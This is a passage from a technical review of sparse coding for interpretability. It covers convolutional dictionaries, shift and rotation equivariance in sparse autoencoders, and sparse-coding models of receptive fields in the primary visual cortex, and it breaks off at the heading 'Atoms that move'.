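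The limit is lower for smooth kernels. The flat kernel (½, ½, ½, ½), shifted by one position, overlaps itself in three places, so its coherence is 3 × ¼ = 0.75. The limit is then ½(1 + 1.33) = 1.17, which allows one coefficient in each stripe of seven positions. Longer flat kernels are also limited to one coefficient per stripe, and their stripes are longer, because any coherence of a third or more allows only one.

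The ambiguity does occur in this case. If a signal has the value ½ at all 12 of its positions, bumps starting at positions 1, 5 and 9 reproduce it exactly, as do bumps at 2, 6 and 10, at 3, 7 and 11, and at 4, 8 and 12 (with wrapping). Each of these codes has three coefficients of 1, so they all have the same number of nonzero coefficients and the same L1 penalty. In each code, the fullest stripe contains two nonzero coefficients, one more than the theorem allows.

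Recovery can succeed despite high coherence. In another experiment by Papyan and colleagues, the kernels were five cosine waves of length 25, whose shifted copies overlap strongly. The signal had 300 positions and 50 non-zero coefficients, or about eight per stripe, and a version of basis pursuit still recovered the code. However, those coefficients had random positions and mixed signs. A flat region is harder because nothing in it marks where one bump ends and the next begins.

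### What this means for smooth feature maps

Where a feature map is smooth, an ordinary SAE will tend to use the same atoms at many adjacent positions. A wide kernel could replace this repetition with a single coefficient, but if the kernel is also smooth, its position is hard to determine. A slight change in the activations could then move the coefficient to the next position or split it between two. Someone using the sparse map to locate a feature would wrongly conclude that the feature had moved.

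One remedy is a stride, which allows kernels only at regular intervals, such as every second or fourth position. Papyan, Romano and Elad (2016) explain in *Convolutional Neural Networks Analyzed via Convolutional Sparse Coding* that a stride shortens the stripes and should lower the coherence. In their example, a wavelet of length 29 placed at every sixth position has a coherence of only 0.00024. With a stride of four, copies of the flat bump do not overlap. But a bump that starts between two permitted positions has no exact code, and the code no longer always shifts with the signal.

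Another remedy is to treat the smooth part separately. In *Deconvolutional Networks*, Zeiler, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) learned kernels from photographs after filtering out gradual changes in brightness. To reconstruct unfiltered photographs, they added an extra map for these changes, with a penalty on steep slopes instead of a sparsity penalty. This works well for photographs when the goal is to capture edges. It is riskier for activations, because the network may use the smooth part, which the sparse code would leave out.

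### Learning the kernels

The theorems above all assume a known dictionary, but an interpretability researcher has to learn the dictionary from the activations. A guarantee that each signal has only one code over a known dictionary does not show that training will find that dictionary. In Korznikov and colleagues' experiments on artificial data, for instance, some SAEs missed nearly all the true directions.

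Wide kernels also introduce an ambiguity that ordinary atoms do not have. In a window of three positions, the kernels (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8) contain the same pattern. Replacing one with the other and shifting every entry of the sparse map by one position to compensate leaves the signal and the number of coefficients unchanged, so training does not favor either placement of the pattern in the window.

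This affects tests of stability between training runs. The cosine similarity of the two kernels is 0.48, below the threshold of 0.7 that Paulo and Belrose used to match atoms, so their method would count one pattern as two. A fair comparison has to try every shift and take the best match.

The problem is worse if one dictionary contains both kernels, because its global version then includes the same atom twice. The coherence is therefore 1, and the uniqueness theorem covers no non-zero code. A convolutional dictionary should contain each pattern only once, but there is good reason for a dictionary trained on separate patches to contain it several times.

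### Training on patches and on whole images

Because whole images were too large for ordinary dictionary learning, researchers usually cut them into small patches and learned a dictionary for the patches. An edge can cross a patch at any point, so the dictionary needs separate atoms for the same edge in different places. When researchers apply the dictionary at every position of an image, they encode the edge again in each patch that contains it, independently of the neighbouring patches.

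Coding patches separately also fails under the convolutional model because a patch at the end of a kernel may contain only the kernel's first or last number, which is not enough to identify the kernel. Papyan and colleagues solve this by coding all the patches, adding up the overlapping reconstructions, and sending the remaining error back to the patches for another round. Repeating these steps leads to the same code as basis pursuit on the whole signal.

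*Learning Convolutional Feature Hierarchies for Visual Recognition* (Kavukcuoglu, Sermanet and colleagues, 2010) reports that training on patches rarely produces anything but detectors for oriented edges. Convolutional training on large image windows also produced detectors for corners, crosses, gratings and spots with a contrasting surround. It reduced the redundancy between codes at neighbouring positions, and its kernels improved performance on several recognition and detection tasks.

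Zeiler and colleagues found that convolutional and patch dictionaries differed in the second layer. They learned 7 by 7 convolutional kernels from pictures of fruit and vegetables and from city scenes, then treated the sparse maps as a new image with many channels and learned a second layer on top. For comparison, they trained a patch dictionary of 100 atoms and built a second layer on its codes in the same way. The first layers looked alike, and both contained oriented edges. The second convolutional layer contained corners, T-junctions and curves, while the second patch layer contained larger versions of the same edges.

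The sparse maps suggest an explanation. As a window slid across an edge, the patch codes switched abruptly from one set of atoms to another. The convolutional maps varied smoothly and preserved location, which gave the second layer consistent arrangements to learn from. Patch coding also needed many more coefficients to reach the same reconstruction error, because it coded each overlapping patch separately.

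The comparison was not perfectly matched, because the convolutional model had 9 first-layer kernels against 100 for the patch dictionary, and the two methods used different algorithms to find their codes. Having only 9 kernels left little room for shifted duplicates. The agreement with Kavukcuoglu and colleagues makes it more likely that the training method mattered, although the two groups disagree about whether its effect already appears in the first layer.

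An SAE trained on shuffled activation vectors is a patch method with patches one position wide. It does not need shifted duplicates within a patch, but it still codes each position separately from its neighbours. Its codes could therefore switch abruptly from one position to the next, even where the activations change gradually. Both of the 2010 comparisons used pixels, so they cannot show how often this happens with the activations of a trained network.

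Convolutional coding also takes more computation. Zeiler and colleagues had no encoder, so they solved a large optimisation problem for every image. For a 150-by-150-pixel image, this took 2.5 seconds in the first layer and 55 seconds in the third. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues trained a one-pass encoder alongside their kernels to avoid this optimisation.

### Reading a network as layers of sparse coding

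Convolutional sparse coding can also serve as a theory of convolutional networks themselves. Papyan, Romano and Elad assume that an image is a sparse combination of kernels, that its code is in turn a sparse combination of larger patterns, and so on:

X = D₁Γ₁, Γ₁ = D₂Γ₂, Γ₂ = D₃Γ₃, …

Here each D is a convolutional dictionary, and each Γ is a code with few non-zero coefficients in any stripe. If the atoms of D₁ are edges, the atoms of D₂ might combine edges into corners.

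The simplest way to estimate Γ₁ is to take the dot product of the image with every atom, subtract a threshold β, and apply ReLU:

Γ̂₁ = ReLU(D₁ᵀX − β)

A convolutional layer with weights D₁ᵀ and bias −β computes exactly this, and the next layer does the same to Γ̂₁. On this reading, running a convolutional network is a quick search for sparse codes, layer by layer. An SAE's encoder uses the same formula, except that here the dictionary consists of the network's own weights.

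The whole set of codes is unique if each layer satisfies the stripe condition for its own dictionary. However, the network's single pass does not recover these codes exactly, even without noise, because it never refits the coefficients. For a two-sided version of ReLU, which also passes on large negative values, Papyan, Romano and Elad prove that a layer with the right threshold finds the correct active atoms if every stripe has fewer than

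½(1 + r/μ)

of them, where r is the smallest non-zero coefficient divided by the largest. Noise and errors from earlier layers lower the limit further. With a coherence of 0.1 and equal coefficients, the limit is five per stripe, as before. If the weakest coefficient is half the strongest, it falls to two. If the weakest is a tenth of the strongest, the guarantee covers nothing. The authors suspect that the ratio matters less in practice, since they assumed the worst possible arrangement of atoms.

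Repeating the thresholding step within each layer removes the dependence on r. The layer then applies the same weights several times, which makes it a small recurrent network with weights tied across depth. *CSC-Unet* (2021) uses such blocks to divide images into labelled regions. But even with exact basis pursuit in every layer, each layer multiplies the error bound by 7.5 times the square root of the number of active coefficients in a patch. With four active coefficients, the factor is 15, so after three layers the bound is 3,375 times the original noise.

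Making every layer sparse at once is also hard. Suppose each atom of D₂ has five non-zero entries and each stripe of Γ₂ has three active coefficients. A patch of Γ₁ can then have 15 non-zero entries, three times the limit for a coherence of 0.1. Papyan, Romano and Elad had to design signals that met their assumptions, using a single kernel per layer, sparse kernels in the deeper layers, and strides.

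These guarantees also hold for fully connected layers, where every input is connected to every output. Convolution mainly makes the limits local. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (Buchanan, Pai et al., 2026) interprets both convolutional networks and transformers as the successive steps of an algorithm that compresses data.

The main weakness of the multilayer theory for interpretability is that it matches a network's formula without showing that trained networks meet its assumptions. Training a classifier does not require a layer's weights to be able to reconstruct the layer's input. The theory also gives every kernel its own channel, so the channels are already the sparse code and an SAE would add nothing. Under superposition, the channels are not the sparse code, and the network's own weights are not the dictionary a researcher is looking for.

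## Features that move across an image

A dictionary may need one atom or hundreds to describe an edge moving across an image, depending on which of the network's activations the SAE receives and how closely they follow the movement.

A function f is equivariant to a transformation g, such as a shift, if f(gx) = g f(x) for every input x. It is invariant to g if the output stays the same, so f(gx) = f(x). For example, the average of a feature map that responds to edges is invariant to shifts, because it depends on the number of edges but not their positions.

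### One edge, three dictionaries

Suppose a layer has a single row of five positions with two channels each. A vertical edge produces the activation vector (3, 4) at its own position and (0, 0) everywhere else. Flattening the layer joins the five vectors into one list of ten numbers:

- edge at the second position: (0, 0, 3, 4, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)
- edge at the third position: (0, 0, 0, 0, 3, 4, 0, 0, 0, 0)

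The dot product of these lists is zero, so an atom that matches one of them is useless for the other. An SAE trained on flattened lists needs five atoms for this one kind of edge, or 784 if the grid has 28 by 28 positions. Each atom can learn only from pictures that have the edge in the right place, and the code doesn't indicate that all 784 atoms stand for the same kind of edge. An SAE trained on the pixels of whole images has the same problem.

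An SAE that receives one position's vector at a time needs only the atom (0.6, 0.8). Its coefficients along the row are (0, 5, 0, 0, 0) before the edge moves and (0, 0, 5, 0, 0) after. The coefficients shift whenever the activation vectors do, even though the SAE receives no spatial information.

Now suppose the edge affects two neighbouring positions, with (3, 4) on its dark side and (4, −3) on its light side. The per-position SAE uses two atoms, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), each with a coefficient of 5. Both coefficients move with the edge, so the code is still equivariant, but it does not show that the two atoms belong to one pattern. A kernel two positions wide would need only one coefficient for the whole edge. Using two atoms also complicates interventions, because deleting one leaves half an edge, which the network may never produce on a real picture.

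### Where exact equivariance fails

The activations so far have moved exactly as the edge did, but in real networks they often don't, partly because of pooling. A pooling layer replaces each small window of a feature map with its maximum or average. The windows usually sit side by side, so a window two positions wide has a stride of two. With these windows, max pooling turns the row (0, 0, 2, 5, 0, 0) into (0, 5, 0). If the input moves two places to the right, the output moves one place and becomes (0, 0, 5). If the input moves only one place, the output is (0, 2, 5), which is not a shifted copy of (0, 5, 0).

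*Shift-Equivariant Complex-Valued Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) traces the problem to the stride. Taking the maximum at every position would be equivariant, but keeping only every second result breaks this. *Symmetry-preserving neural networks in lattice field theories* (2025) shows that convolutions with a stride are also equivariant only to shifts by multiples of that stride. Strides multiply from layer to layer, so a network that halves its resolution three times is exactly equivariant only to shifts by multiples of eight pixels. An edge can then produce different activation vectors depending on how it lines up with the sampling grid, and an SAE may learn several atoms for it.

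In *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026), Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues measured how shifting images affects VGG-16, an image classifier. Its final layers flatten the feature maps and have separate weights for every position. Shifting the images by up to 50 pixels caused an average relative loss of 0.09 in performance. Replacing those layers with one that averages each feature map over all positions reduced the loss to 0.05. The remaining sensitivity varied periodically with the size of the shift, because the pooling windows line up with the picture again only when the shift is a multiple of their width. With flattening, later layers may respond differently to an atom at different positions, even if it represents the same edge everywhere, so testing an intervention at one position does not establish its effect at others.

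Padding causes another kind of failure. At the border of an image, part of the kernel's window lies outside the image, and most networks fill the gap with zeros. The kernel (−1, 1) detects an increase in brightness from left to right. On an evenly grey row (1, 1, 1, 1), it gives 0 everywhere except at the left border, where the step from the added zero to the first pixel gives 1. This false edge stays at the border when the image's content moves.

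The zeros also carry information about position, because the amount of zero padding in a patch indicates how far the patch is from the border (*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, 2024). *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021) found that zero padding gives a network more information about absolute position than copying or reflecting the border pixels or wrapping the image around. *Unveiling The Mask of Position-Information Pattern Through the Mist of Image Features* (2022) found a much stronger position pattern in a trained network than in random ones. Removing the padding did not make a network invariant to shifts, because units whose receptive fields cover the whole canvas can still compute absolute coordinates.

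According to *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021), networks encode position in their channels, and some of this information survives even when a layer averages each feature map over the whole image. A per-position SAE therefore receives position along with content. It might learn an atom for "near the left border", or separate atoms for edges in the middle and edges at the side of the image. Such atoms could be faithful to the network, since it may use position too.

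Images can also shift by a fraction of a pixel. Scanvic, Barthélemy and Tachella (2025), in *Translation-Equivariance of Normalization Layers and Aliasing in Convolutional Neural Networks*, note that ReLU is equivariant to whole-pixel shifts but not to fractional ones, because it creates fine detail that the pixel grid cannot represent. They also tested normalization layers, which rescale activations, on feature maps from the image classifier ResNet-18. They shifted each map before or after normalization and measured the cosine distance between the results. Batch normalization, the usual choice in convolutional networks, had almost no error. A layer that rescales each position's vector separately was exact for whole-pixel shifts but had an error of 0.002 for fractional ones. A layer that learns a separate scale for every position had an error of 0.5, although much of this came from testing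 it with random scales instead of trained ones.

### One atom with a map of coefficients

Tolooshams, Shen and Anandkumar (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability with Sparse Autoencoder Neural Operators*, designed an SAE for whole images that can reuse an atom at any position. Neural operators are networks that treat their input as a continuous function sampled on a grid, so they can work at resolutions they were not trained on. In this SAE, each atom has a whole map of coefficients instead of a single one. The encoder computes a map for every atom and then makes the maps sparse in two steps:

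1. Concept sparsity keeps the k maps with the largest overall size and sets the others to zero. This determines which atoms are active.
2. Domain sparsity keeps only the largest entries within each remaining map. This determines where the atoms are active.

The decoder convolves each map with its atom and adds up the results, as in convolutional sparse coding. Tolooshams and colleagues prove that their SAE computes the same codes as a convolutional SAE with matching weights. Theirs differs mainly in storing each kernel as a set of frequencies. Keeping all the frequencies allows kernels as large as the image, and keeping only the low ones makes the kernels smooth.

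The operator SAE was tested on handwritten digits that moved across a 48-by-48-pixel canvas over 20 frames, and compared with an ordinary, fully connected SAE trained on the flattened images. Both SAEs had 1,000 atoms and coded each frame separately. The ordinary SAE kept switching to different atoms as the digit moved. The operator SAE used almost the same atoms in every frame, and their coefficients followed the digit's path. This result fits the moving-edge example, and any convolutional dictionary should have the same advantage over one trained on flattened images.

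The comparison with convolutional SAEs is therefore more informative. On colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, convolutional SAEs explained at most 60% of the variance with kernels of 5 by 5 pixels, 68% with 10 by 10 and 85% with 20 by 20. The operator SAE explained 95% with all frequencies, but only 80% with 24 of the 32 frequencies in each direction, which is less than the convolutional SAEs with the largest kernels. With all frequencies, its kernels could cover the whole image, so kernel size may account for much of its lead. The degree of localisation of its atoms also changed less as k increased.

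Tolooshams and colleagues also tried data that violated their assumptions. They shuffled the pixels of every photograph in the same random order, which keeps each pixel's values but destroys smooth regions and patterns that recur at different positions. With k = 100, the SAEs explained these shares of the variance in the 32 by 32 images:

| SAE | Normal images | Shuffled pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 23% | 23% |
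| Operator, all frequencies | 51% | 37% |

Shuffling hurt only the operator SAE, as expected, but about half of its lead remained with no spatial structure left to use. One likely reason is that k counts active atoms, and each active atom in the operator SAE had about five non-zero coefficients. At k = 100, the operator SAE therefore had about 500 numbers to describe an image, while the fully connected SAE had 100. With 500 active atoms, the fully connected SAE explained 58% of the variance in the unshuffled images. The operator SAE thus reuses its atoms more, but it does not necessarily describe each image with fewer numbers.

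How much the shuffling hurt reconstruction depended on the number of frequencies. On patches of 8 by 8 pixels, an operator SAE limited to low frequencies explained at most 67% of the variance after shuffling, regardless of the number of atoms, compared with 82% before. With all frequencies and 200 active atoms, it explained about 99% in both cases. A dictionary can therefore reconstruct data well even when it is built on wrong assumptions about the data.

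Tolooshams and colleagues argue that their codes can be unique by using the theorem that limits the number of active coefficients per stripe. They tested how well training recovered ten known waves, each 99 samples long, from artificial signals. The average cosine between the learned and true waves was 0.82 to 0.94 with up to about one active coefficient per 99 samples, but fell to 0.57 with 2.4. Adding coefficients to one wave's map hurt recovery more than activating more waves, because two shifted copies of a smooth wave can have a cosine of 0.98, while different waves have a cosine of at most 0.31. The experiment matches the theorem only loosely, because they had to learn the dictionary and they counted the average number of coefficients rather than the number in the fullest stripe.

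All the real data in these experiments were images. None of the experiments used a trained network's activations, so the results show how to describe moving patterns but not whether a network uses the atoms. The method can be applied to activations, but with 10,000 atoms and inputs of 2,048 numbers, the operator SAE trained about 13 times more slowly than an ordinary SAE and needed 18 times as much memory.

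### Rotations and reflections

Convolution makes a layer equivariant to shifts but not to rotations, so a network that detects a curve at any angle usually has to learn a separate detector for each angle. An ordinary SAE then needs a separate atom for each detector. Sparse coding of images has the same difficulty. *Fast Rotational Sparse Coding* (2018) reports that an ordinary dictionary represents rotated copies of a single pattern less sparsely and with more dimensions than the pattern requires. *The Statistical Inefficiency of Sparse Coding for Images* (2011) replaced many similar atoms with one template and separate variables for its position and other properties. *Disentangling images with Lie group transformations and sparse coding* (2020) likewise describes an image as a sparse combination of patterns followed by an explicit transformation.

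Erdogan and Lucic (2025), in *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders*, apply this idea to a network's activations. They assume that rotating a picture multiplies its activation vector by the same matrix M for every picture. If the upright picture has the activation vector f₁d₁ + f₂d₂, the rotated picture has f₁(Md₁) + f₂(Md₂). Only the atoms change, so one set of coefficients can serve all orientations.

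Write ψ(x) for the activation vector of picture x, and gx for the rotated picture. The simplest of their three losses trains the SAE to turn the rotated picture's vector into the upright one:

‖ψ(x) − SAE(ψ(gx))‖²

The other two losses train the SAE to reconstruct the upright vector from itself, and add a penalty if rotating the picture changes the code or the reconstruction. A separate step fits M by minimising

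‖ψ(gᵖx) − Mᵖψ(x)‖²

where p is the number of rotation steps, such as quarter turns. Reflections need a second matrix.

Erdogan and Lucic first tried the method on artificial vectors with 16 dimensions and 8 to 32 features, each with four or more orientations. With 32 features and four orientations, an ordinary SAE needs 128 atoms, one for each orientation of each feature, and these overlap heavily in 16 dimensions. The equivariant SAEs recovered the true directions better than ordinary ones and detected active features more reliably, especially when there were many features, but their reconstructions were worse. The artificial data satisfied the assumption about M exactly, so this experiment doesn't show whether real networks satisfy it.

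To find out, they trained a small convolutional network to compress pictures of simple shapes into a single vector of 256 numbers and then reconstruct them. This vector has no grid of positions, so a rotation cannot appear in it as movement. For quarter turns, M explained 0.993 of the variance in the rotated pictures' vectors, compared with 0.176 for assuming that nothing changed. When they included reflections, the figures were 0.973 and 0.200. The gain was much smaller in networks whose activations changed little under rotation. M raised the explained variance from 0.950 to 0.981 in a vision transformer, from 0.908 to 0.942 in a convolutional network trained on galaxies, and from 0.777 to 0.883 in a transformer trained on blood cells.

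They then trained classifiers, called probes, on what the SAEs had extracted. For the shapes, the probes covered 180 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a picture contained a certain shape in a certain position. Probes trained on the equivariant SAEs did better than those trained on ordinary SAEs in 79 of 80 comparisons. In one typical setting, with four active atoms, the F1 score (where 1 is perfect) rose from 0.67 to 0.75 for recognising a shape, and from 0.56 to 0.77 for recognising a shape in a particular orientation.

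The second gain may be partly due to the setup. An invariant code does not record how far the picture has turned, so the method needs the number of turns as an extra input to restore the original orientation. The galaxy and blood-cell tests avoid this problem because the probes used only the codes and the labels did not depend on orientation. The equivariant SAEs produced the best probes in those tests too.

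The equivariant SAEs reconstructed less accurately than ordinary ones on the vision transformer, the galaxies and the blood cells, but more accurately than ordinary SAEs of the same size on two small networks trained on shapes. On the galaxies, the equivariant loss that gave the best reconstructions also gave the worst probe results. Reconstruction was again a poor guide to quality, though good probe results don't show that the network uses the information.

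These experiments cover rotations and reflections but not shifts. The vector of 256 numbers presumably changes when a shape moves, but Erdogan and Lucic did not test whether one matrix can also describe that change.

In *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, Gorton (2024) instead learns how each atom changes under rotation through training. A crosscoder is an SAE that reconstructs several activation vectors, such as those of different layers, from one code. Gorton's crosscoder takes the activation vector for an upright picture and predicts the vectors for 32 transformed copies of it, rotated to 16 angles with and without a reflection. Each atom therefore has 32 blocks, one for each copy.

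The training data came from a layer of InceptionV1, the image classifier in which Gorton had earlier looked for curve detectors. For each sampled position, Gorton tracked the same point across the rotated images. Positions outside a central circle were excluded to avoid border effects. Rotating a feature changes only the order of its atom's blocks, so Gorton compared two atoms by trying all 32 reorderings and taking the highest cosine similarity. A curve and its rotated copy therefore count as similar.

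When mapped by these similarities, the atoms formed clearer families than those of an ordinary SAE. The blocks also showed the symmetry of each feature. A line detector's blocks repeated after half a turn, since a line looks the same upside down. A curve detector's blocks repeated only after a full turn. These findings rest on similarities and visualisations, with no interventions on the network. The atoms also become very long, because their length grows with the number of transformations, whereas Erdogan and Lucic need at most two extra matrices.

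Another way is to build the symmetry into the dictionary itself. In *Group Equivariant Sparse Coding* (2023), Shewmake, Miolane and Olshausen make every atom a transformed copy of one template. If the transformations are shifts, this is convolutional sparse coding with a single kernel, and the same formulas also cover rotations. Shewmake and colleagues find the code with an iterative search and prove that the search is equivariant. It is deterministic and always starts from zero, so transforming the image transforms every step in the same way.

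Shewmake and colleagues also consider scenes in which one object moves while the rest stays still. Shifting only that object's coefficients produces the correct new image. This result applies to generating an image from a code. The search for a code that fits a given image might still change other coefficients where objects overlap. In a test on artificial video, the codes moved with the objects, but the team had written the dictionary by hand and generated the scenes from it. *Visual Scene Representation with Hierarchical Equivariant Sparse Coding*, by Shewmake, Buracas and colleagues, extends the approach to objects made of parts.

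### When the network lacks the symmetry

A dictionary with a built-in symmetry may show that symmetry even if the network lacks it. For example, a 6 becomes a 9 when turned upside down. A network that classifies digits has to distinguish the two, and may have a separate feature for each. An SAE trained to give the same code to an image and its rotated copy would describe both digits with the same atoms and distinguish them only by the number of turns. This does no harm for galaxies, because turning a galaxy upside down does not change its type.

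The objection is much weaker for shifts, because weight tying justifies using the same atoms at every position, except at borders and when the shift is not a multiple of the stride. A per-position SAE can learn separate atoms for the border if the activation vectors there differ. Any rotational symmetry, however, has to come from training. *On Symmetries in Convolutional Weights* (2025) averaged the kernels in each layer of several trained networks. Most of the averages were highly symmetric about their centres, but a few in ResNet-18 clearly were not. Even a symmetric average does not show that each feature has a rotated partner.

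Erdogan and Lucic acknowledge that exact symmetry is impossible to enforce on activations unless the network is exactly equivariant. An earlier version of their work, *Group Equivariance Meets Mechanistic Interpretability*, describes SAEs that adapt to how equivariant the network is. The later version initializes M as the identity matrix and fits it to the activations, so it measures part of the symmetry instead of assuming it, though it still assumes that the code is invariant. Group crosscoders assume less, since they don't force an atom's 32 blocks to resemble one another, but they miss anything in the rotated pictures' vectors that can't be predicted from the upright picture's vector.

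The shuffled patches showed that good reconstruction is inconclusive, so a better test is to change the same atom's coefficient at several positions or angles and compare the effects on the network's output. In a network that classifies digits, strengthening an atom shared by 6 and 9 should make the output "6" more likely when a picture of a 6 is upright, and "9" more likely when the picture is rotated 180 degrees. If the atom has the predicted effect in only one orientation, the dictionary has merged features that are separate in the network.

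## Sparse coding as a model of the visual cortex

Primary visual cortex, or V1, is the first area of the cerebral cortex to process signals from the eyes. Each of its neurons responds to a small part of the visual field, and many respond best to edges at a particular angle. V1 resembles a convolutional layer in this respect, but its neurons at different positions need not have the same connections. Neuroscientists used dictionary learning to explain these responses in the 1990s, and many papers on SAEs cite their work as a precedent.

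### Learning atoms from photographs

A neuron's receptive field is the region of the image that affects it and the pattern of light and dark there that excites it most. Simple cells in V1 have receptive fields that are localised (covering a small area), oriented (tuned to one angle) and bandpass (tuned to detail of a certain size). According to Olshausen and Field, earlier attempts to learn patterns from photographs had not produced a full set with all three properties.

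Principal component analysis, for example, produces patterns that spread over the whole patch. It uses only the correlations between pairs of pixels. Photographs have much the same pairwise correlations as random textures with no edges, so both give the same components.

Olshausen and Field started with ten landscape photographs. Broad changes in brightness account for most of the variance in a photograph, so a dictionary trained on squared error would mainly learn to reconstruct blurry shapes. To prevent this, they whitened the pictures, which means that they strengthened fine detail until all scales had similar power. They also removed the very finest detail, which the pixel grid distorts. They then took patches of 16 by 16 pixels and looked for atoms φᵢ and coefficients aᵢ that minimise

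Σ (I − Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ log(1 + (aᵢ/σ)²)

where I is the patch, the first sum runs over its pixels, and λ and σ are constants. The second term favours codes with few large coefficients. With σ = 1, the code (5, 0) has a penalty of 3.26, while (3.54, 3.54), which has the same length, has a penalty of 5.21. Two other penalties, including the L1 penalty that many SAEs use, gave similar results.

During training, a search found the best coefficients for each patch while the atoms stayed fixed. After every 100 patches, the atoms changed slightly to reduce the remaining error. The atoms settled after about 400,000 patches, and the vast majority were localised, oriented and bandpass.

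An atom is a pattern that the model adds to a reconstruction, whereas a receptive field describes which inputs produce a response. Olshausen and Field therefore measured the receptive fields separately, by showing the model a single spot at each position and recording the coefficients. The receptive fields closely resembled the atoms. Each atom covered, on average, 1.1 octaves of spatial frequency (an octave is a doubling of frequency), compared with about 1.5 for simple cells. The atoms were 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about twice as long for the receptive fields of simple cells.

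Olshausen and Field also trained the method on artificial images made of isolated pixels, of gratings that filled the patch, or of overlapping oriented patterns. Each time, it recovered the components used to make the images. The edges it learned from photographs therefore reflect the structure of the photographs as well as the preference for sparse codes.

### A separate atom for every position

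Like other patch dictionaries, the 1996 model must learn the same edge separately at each position. A pattern 6 pixels wide fits into a 16 by 16 patch in 121 positions. Covering eight orientations at every position would take 968 atoms for that size alone, while a convolutional dictionary would need only eight kernels. Olshausen and Field had 192 atoms for all sizes, spread over the possible positions, orientations and scales, so the model has to represent an edge that falls between two atoms as a mixture.

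The number of atoms in a patch dictionary is thus a poor guide to their variety, and the same is true of neurons in V1. Rehn and Sommer (2007), in *A network that uses few active neurones to code visual input*, cite an estimate that about 100,000 V1 neurons analyse the signals from an array of 14 by 14 input fibres. V1 therefore has about 500 times as many neurons as inputs, which makes it about 500 times overcomplete. A convolutional layer with 64 kernels at each of the 196 positions has 12,544 units, so it is 64 times overcomplete with only 64 different patterns. The figure for V1 counts every copy of a pattern, while the size of an SAE dictionary on a convolutional layer counts each atom once.

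Atoms trained at different positions tend to learn similar shapes even when their weights are not tied, because photographs contain similar edges in every part of the frame. V1 could become roughly equivariant to shifts in the same way, without any mechanism for sharing connections.

### Larger dictionaries and stricter sparsity

In *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), Olshausen and Field studied sparse codes with more atoms than the data has effective dimensions. The atoms then overlap, and a sparse code uses only those it needs for a given image. An atom's coefficient therefore depends on which other atoms can explain the same part of the image, and is no longer a weighted sum of pixels. Olshausen and Field suggest this could explain the slight departures from linearity in simple cells.

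More detailed recordings later exposed a mismatch. Receptive fields in cats and monkeys include round blobs and patterns with many parallel stripes, whereas the atoms of the 1996 model were nearly all standard edge detectors. Rehn and Sommer suspected the form of the sparsity penalty. The original penalty discourages large total activity but allows many small coefficients. They replaced it with a fixed cost θ for every active neuron and minimised

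½ ‖x − x̂‖² + θ × (number of active neurons)

where x is the patch and x̂ its reconstruction. An atom of length 1 with coefficient a can lower the first term by at most a²/2, so using it is worthwhile only if a is larger than √(2θ). With their setting of θ = 0.31, coefficients between 0 and 0.79 should not occur, and the trained model had a gap of about that size. Finding the best set of active neurons is too slow in general, so they used an approximate search that a neural network could carry out.

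Both models had three times as many atoms as pixels. Rehn and Sommer compared the models' receptive fields with those of 146 monkey neurons. The original model lacked blob-shaped fields and fields with many stripes, while the new model produced both and came much closer to the recorded range of shapes. It also reproduced a group of perfectly symmetric fields that the original model missed, although it exaggerated the separation between symmetric and asymmetric fields. Rehn and Sommer attribute the variety to the small number of neurons active on each patch, which lets each atom specialise in a narrow selection of images.

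They chose θ for each model by how well its receptive fields matched the recordings, so the close fit partly results from tuning. But they tuned the original model too, and it still didn't match the recordings. The new model also reconstructed patches better than a control in which they deleted the small coefficients from the original model's codes and refitted the rest. Gao and colleagues found a similar advantage for TopK over an L1 penalty in language models.

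Enlarging the dictionary can also produce more varied shapes, even without a stricter penalty. In *Highly overcomplete sparse coding*, Olshausen (2013) kept a soft penalty and increased the number of atoms. As that number approached ten times the number of input dimensions, new kinds of atoms appeared beside the standard edge detectors. The variety of atoms thus depends on the penalty and the size of the dictionary as well as on the photographs. An SAE's atoms likewise depend on the researcher's choices, so a new kind of atom in a larger dictionary is not necessarily a separate feature in the network.

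### Complex cells and groups of atoms

Many V1 neurons are complex cells. Like simple cells, they prefer edges of one orientation, but they keep responding when an edge shifts slightly or its light and dark sides swap. *Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?* (Carandini et al., 2005) reports that researchers who apply the classical definitions find simple and complex cells in about equal numbers. There may be no sharp boundary between the two.

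A single atom of a pixel dictionary cannot behave like a complex cell if its coefficient is a weighted sum of pixels. Reversing light and dark in the image would reverse the coefficient's sign, whereas a complex cell responds equally to both versions. The energy model, the standard explanation of complex cells, squares and adds the outputs of two filters with the same position, orientation and stripe width, but stripes offset by a quarter of a cycle.

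Suppose the two filters' responses to a grating are 5 and 0. If the grating moves by an eighth of a cycle, the responses become 3.54 and 3.54, and after another eighth they are 0 and 5. The sum of their squares stays at 25. In cats, an analysis of the images that preceded each neuron's spikes (electrical pulses) recovered two such filters from most complex cells. In monkeys, some cells had additional filters, including ones that suppressed their responses.

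Hyvärinen and Hoyer showed in 2000 that filters can learn to form such groups from photographs. Their method assigns the filters to small groups and encourages few groups, rather than few filters, to be active. For a group of two coefficients, the corresponding penalty is

√(a₁² + a₂²)

This penalty is 5 at every position of the moving grating. An L1 penalty would rise from 5 when only one filter responds to 7.07 when both respond equally, which discourages using them together. After training, the filters in each group had similar positions, orientations and stripe widths but different phases, so the group's combined strength behaved like the response of a complex cell.

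As the grating moves, the pair of responses traces a circle. If a network stored both responses in its activations, an ordinary SAE might divide this circle among several atoms, as with the hours of the clock, and no single atom would represent the edge independently of its exact position. But unlike a pixel dictionary, an SAE can represent the sum of the two squared responses with a single atom if an earlier layer has computed that sum and stored it along one direction, even though the sum is not a linear function of the pixels.

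Berkes and Wiskott (2005) investigated slowness, instead of sparsity, as an explanation of complex cells. They looked for functions of the image that change as slowly as possible over time. When a vertical edge moves, the pixels under it change quickly, but whether an edge is present changes slowly, so slowness favours responses that tolerate small shifts. Both this approach and the grouped filters produce complex-cell behaviour, so reproducing it does not show which principle the brain follows.

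### Atoms that move

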